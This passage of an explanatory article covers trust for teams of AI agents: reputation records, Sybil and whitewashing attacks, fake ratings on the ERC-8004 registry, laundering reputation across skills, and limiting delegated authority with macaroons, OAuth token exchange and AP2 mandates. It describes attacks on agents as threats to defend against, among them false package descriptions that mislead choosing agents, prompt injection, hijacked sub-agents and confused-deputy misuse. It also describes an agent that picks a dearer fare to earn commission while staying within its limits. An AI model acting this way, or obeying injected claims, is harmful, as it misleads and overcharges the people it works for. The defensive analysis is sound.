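The agency's agent therefore needs 8 successful jobs with no failures to reach 0.90, the delegation threshold for the booking with the €90 change fee. It needs 98 to reach 0.99, the threshold for the non-cancellable ticket. An instance that ends after five jobs reaches neither threshold. With one failure on its record, the agent needs 17 successes to reach 0.90 and 197 to reach 0.99.

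The earlier figures of 29 and 299 clean jobs were higher because they were calculated using a stricter standard, 95% confidence that the agent is better than the threshold. After only 8 clean jobs, there is a 39% chance that the agent's true reliability is below 0.90. A traveller who wants to come out ahead on average can accept that, but one who can't risk a bad booking should wait for a longer record.

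A reputation system also needs some customers to delegate to agents that have no record yet. At an expected reliability of 0.50, a traveller loses €40 on average by delegating without checking, but gains €3 on average with the perfect €2 check from the earlier example. Newcomers can therefore earn a record on work that customers check, and customers can base their reports on the results.

An agent's record is accurate only if customers notice bad work. If travellers notice only half of their bad bookings, an agent that is right 80% of the time will seem to be right 90% of the time, however many jobs it does. This is a risk with flights, because a traveller may never learn that there was a cheaper seat.

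### What should the record belong to?

If 20 instances of the agency's agent each complete five clean jobs, their combined record of 100 clean jobs gives an expected reliability of just over 0.99. Pooling the jobs makes sense only if the instances are alike, and every way of pooling hides some differences between them.

| The record belongs to | What it hides |
|---|---|
| The operator | Differences between the operator's agents, and changes to any of them |
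| The model version | The instructions, tools and commercial aims that each operator adds |
| The role credential | Differences between careful and careless holders of the same role |

The operator's record is usually the best one for the traveller to use, because the operator can lose business and pay refunds. A model version's record grows faster, since thousands of operators may use that version, but it is little help in judging an agency that has told its agent to favour fares with a commission. A shared record for everyone with a "ticket buyer" credential mainly shows how well the issuer selects them. It also gives each holder less reason to take care, because the others share the blame for a bad booking.

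Updates can make an operator's record stale. Suppose the agency's agents complete 98 clean jobs, and the agency then switches to a cheaper model that is right only 85% of the time. If customers keep adding the new results to the old ones, their estimate of the agency's reliability should stay above 90% for about 180 more jobs, and about 27 of those will go wrong.

Starting a new record with every update would avoid this, but a good agency would have to complete 8 clean jobs again each time. A compromise is to give old jobs less weight. If each of the 98 counts as a tenth of a job, the new model starts at 0.92 and typically falls below 0.90 after about four bookings. This works only if customers know when the model has changed, and they may have to rely on the agency to tell them.

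### Why newcomers have to pay dues

An operator with a bad record may also be able to drop it and come back under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what this does to cooperation. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs, round after round. After each round a share α of the players leaves, and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but a player who changes names looks exactly like a newcomer. In each meeting, a player earns:

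| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

When names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the last round. If players can change names freely, one can cheat, earn 2 instead of 1, and return under a new name to be trusted as a newcomer. In theory, the group could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. But then one malicious player, or one honest player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

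Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats, which makes an established name worth keeping. The size of the dues can be derived in three steps if the group is very large and mistakes are rare.

1. Let r be the probability that an established player cheats a newcomer. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and being cheated costs 2, so the dues cost 2(1 − α)r on average.
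2. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α and gains 1 by cheating, which is worth αr on average. An established name is therefore worth 2(1 − α)r + αr = (2 − α)r more per round than a new one.
3. A player who cheats another established player gains 1 now and loses that difference in the next round, if still in the game. Cheating doesn't pay if (1 − α)(2 − α)r ≥ 1.

If 10% of players leave after each round, r has to be about 0.58, so newcomers get cheated in more than half of their meetings with established players. Each time, the pair earns a total of 1 instead of 2. The whole group loses α/(2 − α), or about 5%, of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large group where people can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, so such a group can't avoid some distrust of honest newcomers.

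The condition has no solution when α is above about 0.38, because r can't be more than 1. Players then last 2.6 rounds or less on average, and too few of them stay long enough for a good reputation to be worth protecting. This applies to an agent that exists for one or two jobs but not to its operator, which is another reason to keep the record in the operator's name.

Dues can be milder in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that newcomers trading cards for the game Magic have to send their cards first. A new booking agency could similarly agree to take its commission only after the trip.

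### Entry fees and permanent pseudonyms

A group can charge for each new name instead of mistreating newcomers. Someone else can use the money, so it isn't wasted, and newcomers can expect trust from the start. But the same fee is a greater burden on poor people than on wealthy ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and then paying for a new name. A poor player expects to earn at most 10 from the whole game, and so would stay out. A fee for registering agents could likewise shut out a one-person travel agency without deterring a large fraudster.

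Their other remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one for a particular setting, such as a group of support forums. People can still take part under ordinary names, but others will distrust them, so honest people choose the permanent identifier. It doesn't have to reveal who they are. In a method called a blind signature, a person disguises a new cryptographic key by multiplying it by a random number, the intermediary signs the disguised key, and the person removes the disguise. The intermediary knows that this person has received an identifier, but not which one.

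An intermediary for agents would have to limit how many identifiers each operator can hold, since anyone can start another copy of an agent in seconds. This is harder than limiting identifiers per person was on a forum, because someone who can set up a new company cheaply can get a new identifier for it unless the intermediary checks who owns the company.

### Ratings from false identities

When names are free, an operator can also create many identities that praise each other or their creator, which is called a Sybil attack. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function can rule this out. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on whose ratings they are. Scores in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, are symmetric.

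In the proof, an attacker uses false identities to copy the entire network of ratings, including the agent with the highest score. That agent's copy has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score.

Scores can resist the attack if they depend on who is asking. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation necessary for a Sybil-proof system. One method treats each rating as a pipe with a width and scores a stranger by how much could flow to it from the person asking. If the only pipe from any honest party to the attacker has a width of 2, none of the identities the attacker creates behind it can score more than 2, however many there are. The traveller's agent must still treat them as a group when it decides how much to risk, because otherwise a hundred of them could each cheat it a little.

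This protection also puts honest strangers at a disadvantage, because the booking agency scores zero if no chain of ratings connects it with the traveller's company. A personal score therefore helps most when the two agents are new to each other but their operators have business partners in common.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a shared registry for agents from different organisations. It uses blockchains, public ledgers that many computers keep in common and that no single company controls. The design has three parts:

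- An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it.
- A reputation registry records ratings.
- A validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work.

The first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating from then until 13 May on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

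| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of these with any unflagged rating | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

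Most registrations were placeholders, and the share of agents that worked may be even smaller than the second row suggests. Xiong and colleagues' summary describes the agents' endpoints (the addresses where others can reach them) as live, but their classification required only a valid file that listed an endpoint.

Across all three blockchains, about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents still had at least one rating after the researchers removed the flagged ones. To find coordinated reviewers, they traced who first funded each reviewer's account and grouped accounts with a common source. The largest groups also went through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of customers. A common source of funds alone doesn't prove fraud, since a company might fund accounts for its real customers.

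The flagged ratings sometimes lowered agents' scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the reviewers may have wanted to create activity more than to promote anyone.

Cheating was easy because the registry barred only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, and owners could get round this by opening another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The ratings also used different scales. Some reviewers gave marks out of 5, others out of 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

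The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which one absurd number can wreck. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would help only a little. To raise an average from m to a target τ, an attacker would then need

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, where n is the number of existing ones. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect ones to reach 90, which cost less than three cents in total on Base. For the median agent, one was enough.

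The standard's designers expect customers to choose which reviewers to count, or to use separate scoring services, rather than rely on the plain average. They warn that unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks. Xiong and colleagues reply that services which rate the reviewers do not yet exist, and that scoring services still have to work from the same poor ratings.

### Have revisions fixed it?

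One revision to the standard made false ratings easier. An earlier version on Ethereum's website required scores to be between 0 and 100 and required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied required neither. The signature would have kept out hostile strangers, but an operator could still have given permission to its own fake clients and refused it to customers who seemed likely to complain.

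Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and recommended changes for the next version. Each label should have a fixed scale, and the summary should use a median or drop extreme values. Reviewers should have to show proof of a payment or a completed task. The registry should limit the influence of each person or company instead of each account, and influence should cost more when more money depends on the score.

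A payment requirement would have to account for operators who pay their own agents through false clients. The operator gets the money back, so each false rating costs only the transaction fee. Limits per company are stronger, but they require somebody to establish which accounts belong to the same company, a problem that a registry without a central authority was supposed to avoid.

One proposed extension, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would add penalties that stay on an agent's record. It would also halve the score of an agent with only one rating and give full credit at 1,024 ratings, which would discourage customers from relying on scores based on few ratings. But at the median price on Base, an operator could buy 1,024 ratings for less than $3, so the rule needs a way to exclude false ones.

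Better averages or more ratings would not solve the problem of stale records. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a contributor pointed out that the standard cannot verify that a running agent matches its published description. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a careless operator could buy one with a good record. Such sales can also do some good. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis on a market where people can sell their names privately, which gives them a reason to behave well until they leave.

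A public record also has a drawback for honest users. According to *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, the registry permanently publishes which account rated which agent and for what kind of task. A company's competitors could use this to work out which agents it hires.

### A separate reputation for each skill

An agency's agent may be excellent at booking hotels and poor at booking flights, so a single overall score would be misleading. Xia and Wang examined this with published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in apps. They compared 14 agents on 168 tasks in seven apps. The phone, payment and music apps each had a different best agent.

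Using the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 48.8% for the best single agent. Luck may explain part of that gain, because the same runs were used to choose the agents and to score them. On a harder set of 380 tasks, separate scores for each app brought almost no benefit.

Separate scores also leave less evidence for each skill. If eight clean jobs are enough for one threshold, an agent with seven skills might need 56. Xia and Wang borrow evidence from related skills, for example by counting each hotel booking as a tenth of a flight booking. In a simulation with one job per agent and skill, borrowing reduced the shortfall against always choosing the best agent from 0.176 to 0.107. It helped most when agents differed a lot, records were short and the skills were in fact related.

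Borrowing also lets an agent launder its reputation. Suppose an agent has done B hotel bookings, all perfect, and no flights. With the weight of one tenth, the weighted average for flights is

0.1B / 0.1B = 1.

The weight cancels out, so a single hotel booking gives an agent a perfect score for flights. When Xia and Wang tried this on the AppWorld agents, with note-taking as the easy skill and phone tasks as the target, the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of easy jobs that count made no difference, because one was enough.

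Much of this weakness comes from using an average with no prior. With the uniform prior, the same agent's expected reliability for flights after B hotel bookings is (0.1B + 1)/(0.1B + 2). The first booking raises it only from 0.50 to 0.52, and reaching 0.90 takes 80 bookings. Laundering would still be possible, but it would take many more bookings.

In Xia and Wang's tests, the attack stopped working when agents could borrow evidence only after doing at least one job that needed the relevant skill. An attacker can respond by doing one such job badly and relying on many easy ones. If a hotel booking counts one tenth as much as a flight booking, 90 perfect hotel bookings and one failed flight booking still average 0.90. A customer with a lot at stake should therefore check how many flights an agent has booked, as well as its score.

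### Who may say what about whom

A reputation system also needs rules about who may contribute. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose software packages by reading the publishers' descriptions. In the attack they tested, a publisher used its own package's description to claim falsely that a competitor's package was no longer being developed. The claim worked in all 72 test cases with the main agent and in about half of the decisions by 13 other agents, though some of those agents were never fooled.

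It can be difficult to decide whether such a claim is true, but it is much easier to decide whether the publisher has standing to make it, meaning its identity entitles it to make claims about that subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a competitor's, and the catalogue already records who owns each package. A filter based on this rule stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

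The system has to apply the rule itself. When Louck and colleagues only labelled each description with its publisher's name, the attack still succeeded all 72 times. The agent repeated the label but still accepted the claim. A valid signature hardly helped either, because the publisher really had written the text.

For flights, the same principle would let an agency describe its own service, and let a customer rate an agency after buying a ticket from it. Neither the agency nor a rival could rate it. This is stricter than ERC-8004, which let almost anyone rate an agent. But having standing is not evidence of honesty. An agency can still lie about its own fares, and a rival can gain standing to rate it by buying one cheap ticket.

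### Deposits in place of a history

A newcomer with no record can put down a deposit, or bond, instead. By the earlier rule, the deposit has to be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If the agency can gain €50 by cheating and the chance of detection is 0.25, the deposit has to be at least €200. This doesn't depend on the agency's past or future work, so a deposit suits a team that will exist only once.

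A good reputation replaces part of the deposit. If getting caught would also cost the agency €120 in future business, a deposit of €80 is enough. New operators would therefore deposit more than established ones. This resembles the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that honest newcomers get their deposits back.

Somebody has to decide when to take the deposit. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees partly because a bond needs a central authority to judge behaviour. In *ERC-8183*, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose giving this decision to an evaluator for each job. The client locks up the payment, the agent submits its work, and only the evaluator can mark the job as completed. If the job expires first, the client gets a refund. Withholding payment works like a small deposit, so if the agency would lose a €30 fee when caught, it needs a deposit of only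 €170.

Evaluators' mistakes make deposits more expensive. Suppose the evaluator wrongly takes the deposit from 2% of honest agencies. Cheating then raises the chance of losing it by only 0.23, from 0.02 to 0.25, so the deposit has to be 50/0.23, or about €217. An honest agency loses €4.35 per booking on average and will probably add that to its price.

The deposit also has to outlast the team, because a booking may take twenty minutes but the traveller might discover a problem a month later. An agency that takes 1,000 bookings a day and leaves each €200 deposit in place for 30 days would have €6 million locked up. A single €200 deposit covering all its bookings would be far too small, because the agency could cheat on a thousand of them and gain €50,000 before losing the deposit.

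A deposit large enough to deter cheating doesn't show that an agent is competent, since an honest agent may still misread the date. But if the agency also loses its deposit for careless mistakes, bad work becomes expensive. With a €200 deposit and the same 0.25 chance of detection, an agency whose agent fails on 20% of bookings loses an average of €10 per booking, and one whose agent fails on 1% loses €0.50. A careless agency may then not offer a deposit, so a stranger's willingness to offer one is some evidence that its work is good.

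## How is authority passed from agent to agent without growing?

A deposit gives the booking agency a reason not to cheat, but its agent may still overspend by mistake. The traveller can guard against this by limiting what the agent can do with the traveller's money. The limit must still apply each time authority is passed on, from the traveller's agent to the agency's agent and then to the airline's. Under a rule called attenuation, an agent can pass on no more authority than it received. Engineers have had good tools for enforcing this rule for over a decade, but the tools work best when the service that grants the authority also checks it. There is still no widely used way to apply them between agents whose operators have no prior agreement.

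### What an agent takes on with a task

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent takes on authority and responsibility along with a task. In their framework, how much authority it should get depends largely on whether its actions can be undone and whether anyone can check its work.

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, such as holding a seat for an hour. Buying a non-refundable ticket would not qualify, because it can't be undone. Where a mistake could do serious harm, an agent would get permission only for the duration of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. The paper also proposes splitting up a task until each part has a result that someone can verify. For example, "list the fares from Lisbon to Oslo on 4 March" is easier to check than "find a good flight."

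They also borrow two ideas from research on people. One is the authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience large enough to stop people communicating properly. The senior person may give too few instructions, and the junior one may not dare to object, as happened with the nurses who doubted the doctors' decisions in the Bromiley case. A strong orchestrator could likewise give a weaker sub-agent a job that is too hard for it, and a sub-agent trained to be agreeable might accept.

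A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. For today's models, it covers roughly everything that their safety training and instructions don't forbid. Suppose a traveller has to be in Oslo for a wedding at noon on Saturday. The traveller's agent asks a travel agency's agent for "the cheapest flight on Saturday". That agent passes the request to the airline's agent, which sells a seat on a plane that lands at nine in the evening. None of the three agents had a reason to refuse, and a longer chain would have created more chances for misunderstanding. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is allowed but ambiguous. They add that people who get too many such questions start approving everything, so agents should ask only about uncertain or important decisions.

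Their paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that agents would ask at the right moments. Asking also depends on the model's judgement, whereas ordinary software can enforce limits on authority whatever the model decides.

### Acting as the traveller or for the traveller

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to give it the user's own access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because the service can't tell the agent from the user. An agent that passes the token to a sub-agent passes on everything the token allows.

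The standard offers delegation as an alternative, in which the agent keeps its own identity. The agent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing the traveller and one representing the agent. If the server's policy allows the agent to act for the traveller, the server issues a new token that names both. The new token can be limited to one service, certain actions and a short period. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts a minute.

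If the traveller's agent and then the agency's agent each make such an exchange, the airline could receive a token with these contents:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | Traveller |
| Current actor | Agency's agent |
| Earlier actor | Traveller's agent |
| Intended recipient | Airline |
| Scope | Book a flight |
| Expiry | One minute after issue |

The airline now knows that an agent made the booking and whom it was acting for. But under the standard, the airline may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, such as the subject and scope, because earlier actors are "informational only". The standard also lets the authorisation server decide whether a new token carries less authority than the old one. An airline that sees only the new token can't check whether the authority grew on the way.

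The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard has no common rules for extending and validating a chain of actors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and other companies, proposes six sets of rules to fill this gap. The sets differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

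Token exchange requires a request to a server at every handover. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the macaroon, a token that any holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it.

Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but someone without the key can't produce the right code for a new message or work out the key from codes they have seen.

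Suppose the traveller's payment service creates a macaroon that lets its holder charge the traveller's account. The service picks a secret root key and an identifier for the macaroon, and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

Each added limit gets a signature that uses the previous signature as its key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "price at most €250")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "Lisbon to Oslo only")

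s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "valid until 14:10")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the limits and only the latest signature. In the flight example, it passes through three hands.

| Handover | Limit added | Signature the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service to traveller's agent | The price cap the traveller chose | s₁ |
| Traveller's agent to agency's agent | One route | s₂ |
| Agency's agent to airline's agent, at 14:00 | A ten-minute expiry | s₃ |

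At 14:04 the airline's agent sends the macaroon to the payment service and asks for €180 for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo. The service finds the root key for the identifier, recomputes all four signatures and compares the last one with s₃. It then checks the request against each limit and pays.

If the airline's agent deleted the expiry, it would need s₂ to make the macaroon valid again, but it never received s₂ and can't work it out from s₃. If it changed €250 to €1,250, every signature from s₁ onwards would be wrong. It could add a limit of "price at most €1,250", but the €250 cap would still apply, because a request has to satisfy every limit. An agent that has fallen for a prompt injection can't get around these limits either, because no text can make the payment service accept a wrong signature.

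The order in which limits are added matters. The expiry restricts only the airline's agent, because the agency's agent still has its own copy of the macaroon, with s₂ and no expiry. It could use that copy at 15:00 or give it to someone else. A traveller who wants all the authority to end at 14:10 has to include the expiry from the start.

The price cap also applies to each request separately. Unless the payment service records each use of the macaroon, the airline's agent could charge €250 several times before 14:10. A macaroon works for whoever holds it, so a thief could use a copy. One defence is a limit that requires fresh proof from another service, for example that the person making the request has logged in.

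The main drawback for a team of strangers is that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key could create a macaroon with no limits. The agency's agent therefore can't tell by itself whether a macaroon from the traveller's agent is genuine. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens of either kind for agents, such as one that lets a sub-agent read a single project folder and change nothing.

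### Cancelling authority early

Suppose the traveller changes plans at 14:03. In the macaroon example, the payment service receives every attempt to pay, so it can stop accepting the macaroon's identifier. All the copies then fail, including those the service had no record of.

Cancellation is harder when the party that checks a token is not the one that issued it. If the airline accepts tokens signed by the traveller's platform, it has to find out when the platform has cancelled one. It could ask the platform before every action, but that takes time, fails when the platform is offline, and reveals to the platform where and when its customers' agents are acting. The airline could instead keep its own list of cancelled tokens, which may be out of date.

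Cancelling the traveller's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that servers have issued in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass on the cancellation.

Short lifetimes reduce the need to cancel tokens, because a token soon stops working anyway. If the traveller is equally likely to cancel at any point in a token's life, a ten-minute token remains usable for another five minutes on average, and a one-minute token for 30 seconds. But shorter-lived tokens need more renewals. A 20-minute booking needs two ten-minute tokens or 20 one-minute tokens. If each token request fails 1% of the time and the agent can't retry, the booking fails about 2% of the time with ten-minute tokens and 18% with one-minute tokens.

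These methods can be combined. Birgisson and colleagues suggest a macaroon that works only with recent proof from a revocation service that the authority is still valid. The macaroon can then last longer, while each proof lasts only seconds. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel tokens automatically along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or its behaviour looked suspicious. That would stop a hijacked agent quickly, but a false alarm would interrupt honest work. None of these methods can undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

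### Signed instructions to pay

A purchase involves several companies, and each may want proof of what the traveller agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which the merchant verifies, and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. An open checkout mandate sets out the user's limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase.

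If the traveller won't be there to approve the final purchase, the process works like this:

1. The traveller's agent drafts open mandates for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 4 March for at most €250. The traveller approves them on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a description of the purchase, including the price.
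3. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that purchase and sends them with the open ones.
4. The airline checks that the purchase is within the traveller's limits. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate in the same way.

Unlike a macaroon, a mandate can be checked by several companies, and a thief can't use an open one without the agent's private key. The agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the first purchase. The specification makes the agent responsible for following this rule, so a hijacked agent might reuse a mandate unless the payment companies also track its use.

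Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The traveller's agent can buy a ticket from the agency or the airline, but the specification has no procedure for passing the mandate to the agency's agent so that it can shop on the traveller's behalf. Tomašev and colleagues add that a mandate limits the traveller's loss, but that AP2 can't verify the quality of the work. It also can't withhold payment until someone has checked the result, or recover the money afterwards.

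Payment companies are still working on common rules. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, announced it would develop specifications based partly on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which manages the standards for chip cards, was developing a way for companies handling a card payment to see what the consumer had authorised. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, described how to confirm an agent's authority as an unresolved question. Shikiar has an interest in promoting new standards, but EMVCo's project suggests that the card companies see the same problem.

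### When the companies have no agreement

Shops and banks already belong to the same card payment networks, an advantage that most delegation lacks. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) considers what happens when an agent presents authority from a company that the recipient has never dealt with. Reece, a consultant, wrote it as an individual draft for the IETF. It sets out ten requirements but doesn't propose a solution.

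As with SPIFFE certificates, the airline needs the unknown company's public key and proof that the key belongs to that company. Publishing keys in a standard place provides the key but not the proof. Reece argues that no technical method can provide that proof entirely on its own, because somebody has to connect the key with the real company at least once. After that, the company can use its old key to vouch for each new one, so the airline doesn't have to start again with every booking. This helps a short-lived team only if the operators remember the connection, because the instances may never interact again.

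The airline should then be able to verify, without contacting the traveller's platform, that no agent in the chain received more authority than the one before it and that nobody changed the name of the principal. It should also check separately that the agency's agent is allowed to change bookings and that this booking belongs to the traveller it is acting for. If the airline checked only the first, someone could trick the agent into changing another customer's flight. Security researchers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. Giving the agent all of the traveller's permissions would be a poor solution, because anyone who hijacked the agent would get them too.

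Some limits require a person to approve an action just before it happens. Reece wants this requirement to stay attached to the authority when it is passed on, so that if the traveller insists on approving every non-refundable ticket, the agency's agent can't drop the condition. The approval should cover one exact purchase and work only once. Even such an approval wouldn't prove that the traveller had understood what was on the screen.

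All of this assumes that the agent can get access only through its token. If the traveller's agent also has the traveller's saved password, it can log in to the airline's website, where the token's limits don't apply.

Reece concludes that no widely deployed method meets all these needs. Prasad and colleagues found a similar gap in token exchange. So did McGuinness (2026), whose *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent agents acting for users across organisations. People who propose new standards have a reason to find gaps in the old ones, but these three drafts have different authors, who largely agree about what is missing.

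### Do agent frameworks limit authority?

Developers often build agents with ready-made frameworks, so a framework's default settings affect how many agents have proper limits. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 31 August 2026) checks three frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, against eight requirements. It assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the model and examines what would still limit the agent.

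| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority can be traced back to a person | No | Partly |
| Each handover can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A stolen credential is useless to the thief | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Cancellation reaches everyone who checks | No | Partly |
| A complete log reveals any tampering | No | No |
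| Software outside the model decides what is allowed | No | Partly |

The results describe default settings, and developers can add their own controls. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. They ran a test only on LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. Their ratings of MCP are not entirely reliable, because another table in the paper gives different answers for automatic key changes, cancellation and logs.

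They also built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every action. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a hijacked sub-agent with an unrestricted token could perform all 8,100 possible actions, while one behind the broker could perform 1.5 on average. This difference follows mostly from the set-up, because an unrestricted token allows everything by definition and the sub-agent's task involved 1.5 actions on average. The simulation shows that the broker enforced the limits it was given, but not that people would set suitable limits for real tasks. A more useful result is that each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the broker out.

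Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind called LLM Shield, so they benefit if developers think the frameworks are unsafe. But others have reached similar conclusions about the frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi describe an audit by Mellafe Zuvic of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, none checked whether an agent had permission for each specific action, including details such as the amount, before carrying it out. Mellafe Zuvic also proposes a remedy, but has no stated link to VotalAI. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. Over 40% offered tools without checking who was calling, and all 119 of the tested servers that used OAuth had at least one flaw in how they checked identity.

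Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also criticised MCP for giving a caller either full use of a tool or none. The claim that common tools leave it to developers to limit authority is therefore well supported. The only evidence that VotalAI's approach is the right remedy comes from VotalAI's own tests.

### Bad choices within the limits

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused-deputy attacks. It can block them only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's limits. Reece states that such limits don't stop an agent from misusing authority it legitimately has, for example after a prompt injection.

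Suppose the cheapest suitable flight from Lisbon to Oslo costs €180, and the agency's agent picks one for €240 because that flight pays a higher commission. The price is under the cap, the route is right and the macaroon has not expired, so the payment service pays.

The cap still helps, because it reduces the most the traveller can overpay from €990, the extra price of the business-class ticket over the cheap one, to €70. If the agent saves the traveller €10 worth of effort, the delegation threshold falls from 0.99 to 70/80, or 0.875. But a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day could waste the whole €250, which puts the threshold at 250/260, or about 0.96.

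The traveller could add the date to the limits and lower the cap to €200, but tighter limits also block good choices. If the last €180 seat sells during the search and the next one costs €205, the agent can't buy a ticket. The payment service also can't enforce an instruction to buy the best flight, because it has no information about which other flights were available or how much the traveller would pay to avoid a six-hour stopover.

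## Who answers for what the team did after it has disbanded?

Even with limits on authority, some travellers will get the wrong ticket, and by the time they complain, the agents that booked it will be gone. The companies behind the agents will still exist, but each can blame the others. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

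Dennis Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, taking into account whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group, since this can punish a leader who did not know about the mistake or members who objected to it.

That requires evidence about each contributor, and nobody can question an instance that has ended, so somebody has to record what the agents do as they work. If the booking goes wrong, somebody then has to work out which step caused the harm and decide who pays. Even complete records don't always reveal the cause, and a company can owe a refund for a mistake that another company's agent made.

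### Recording what happened

Suppose the traveller asks for "a cheap flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 4 March" without setting a price limit. An economy seat costs €180, but the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket for €1,170. In their draft of September 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz describe how to keep records of a booking like this. Each party records its own part of the work, using four types of record:

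- An interaction record contains what a user and an agent, or two agents, said to each other, including any approvals.
- A delegation record states who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
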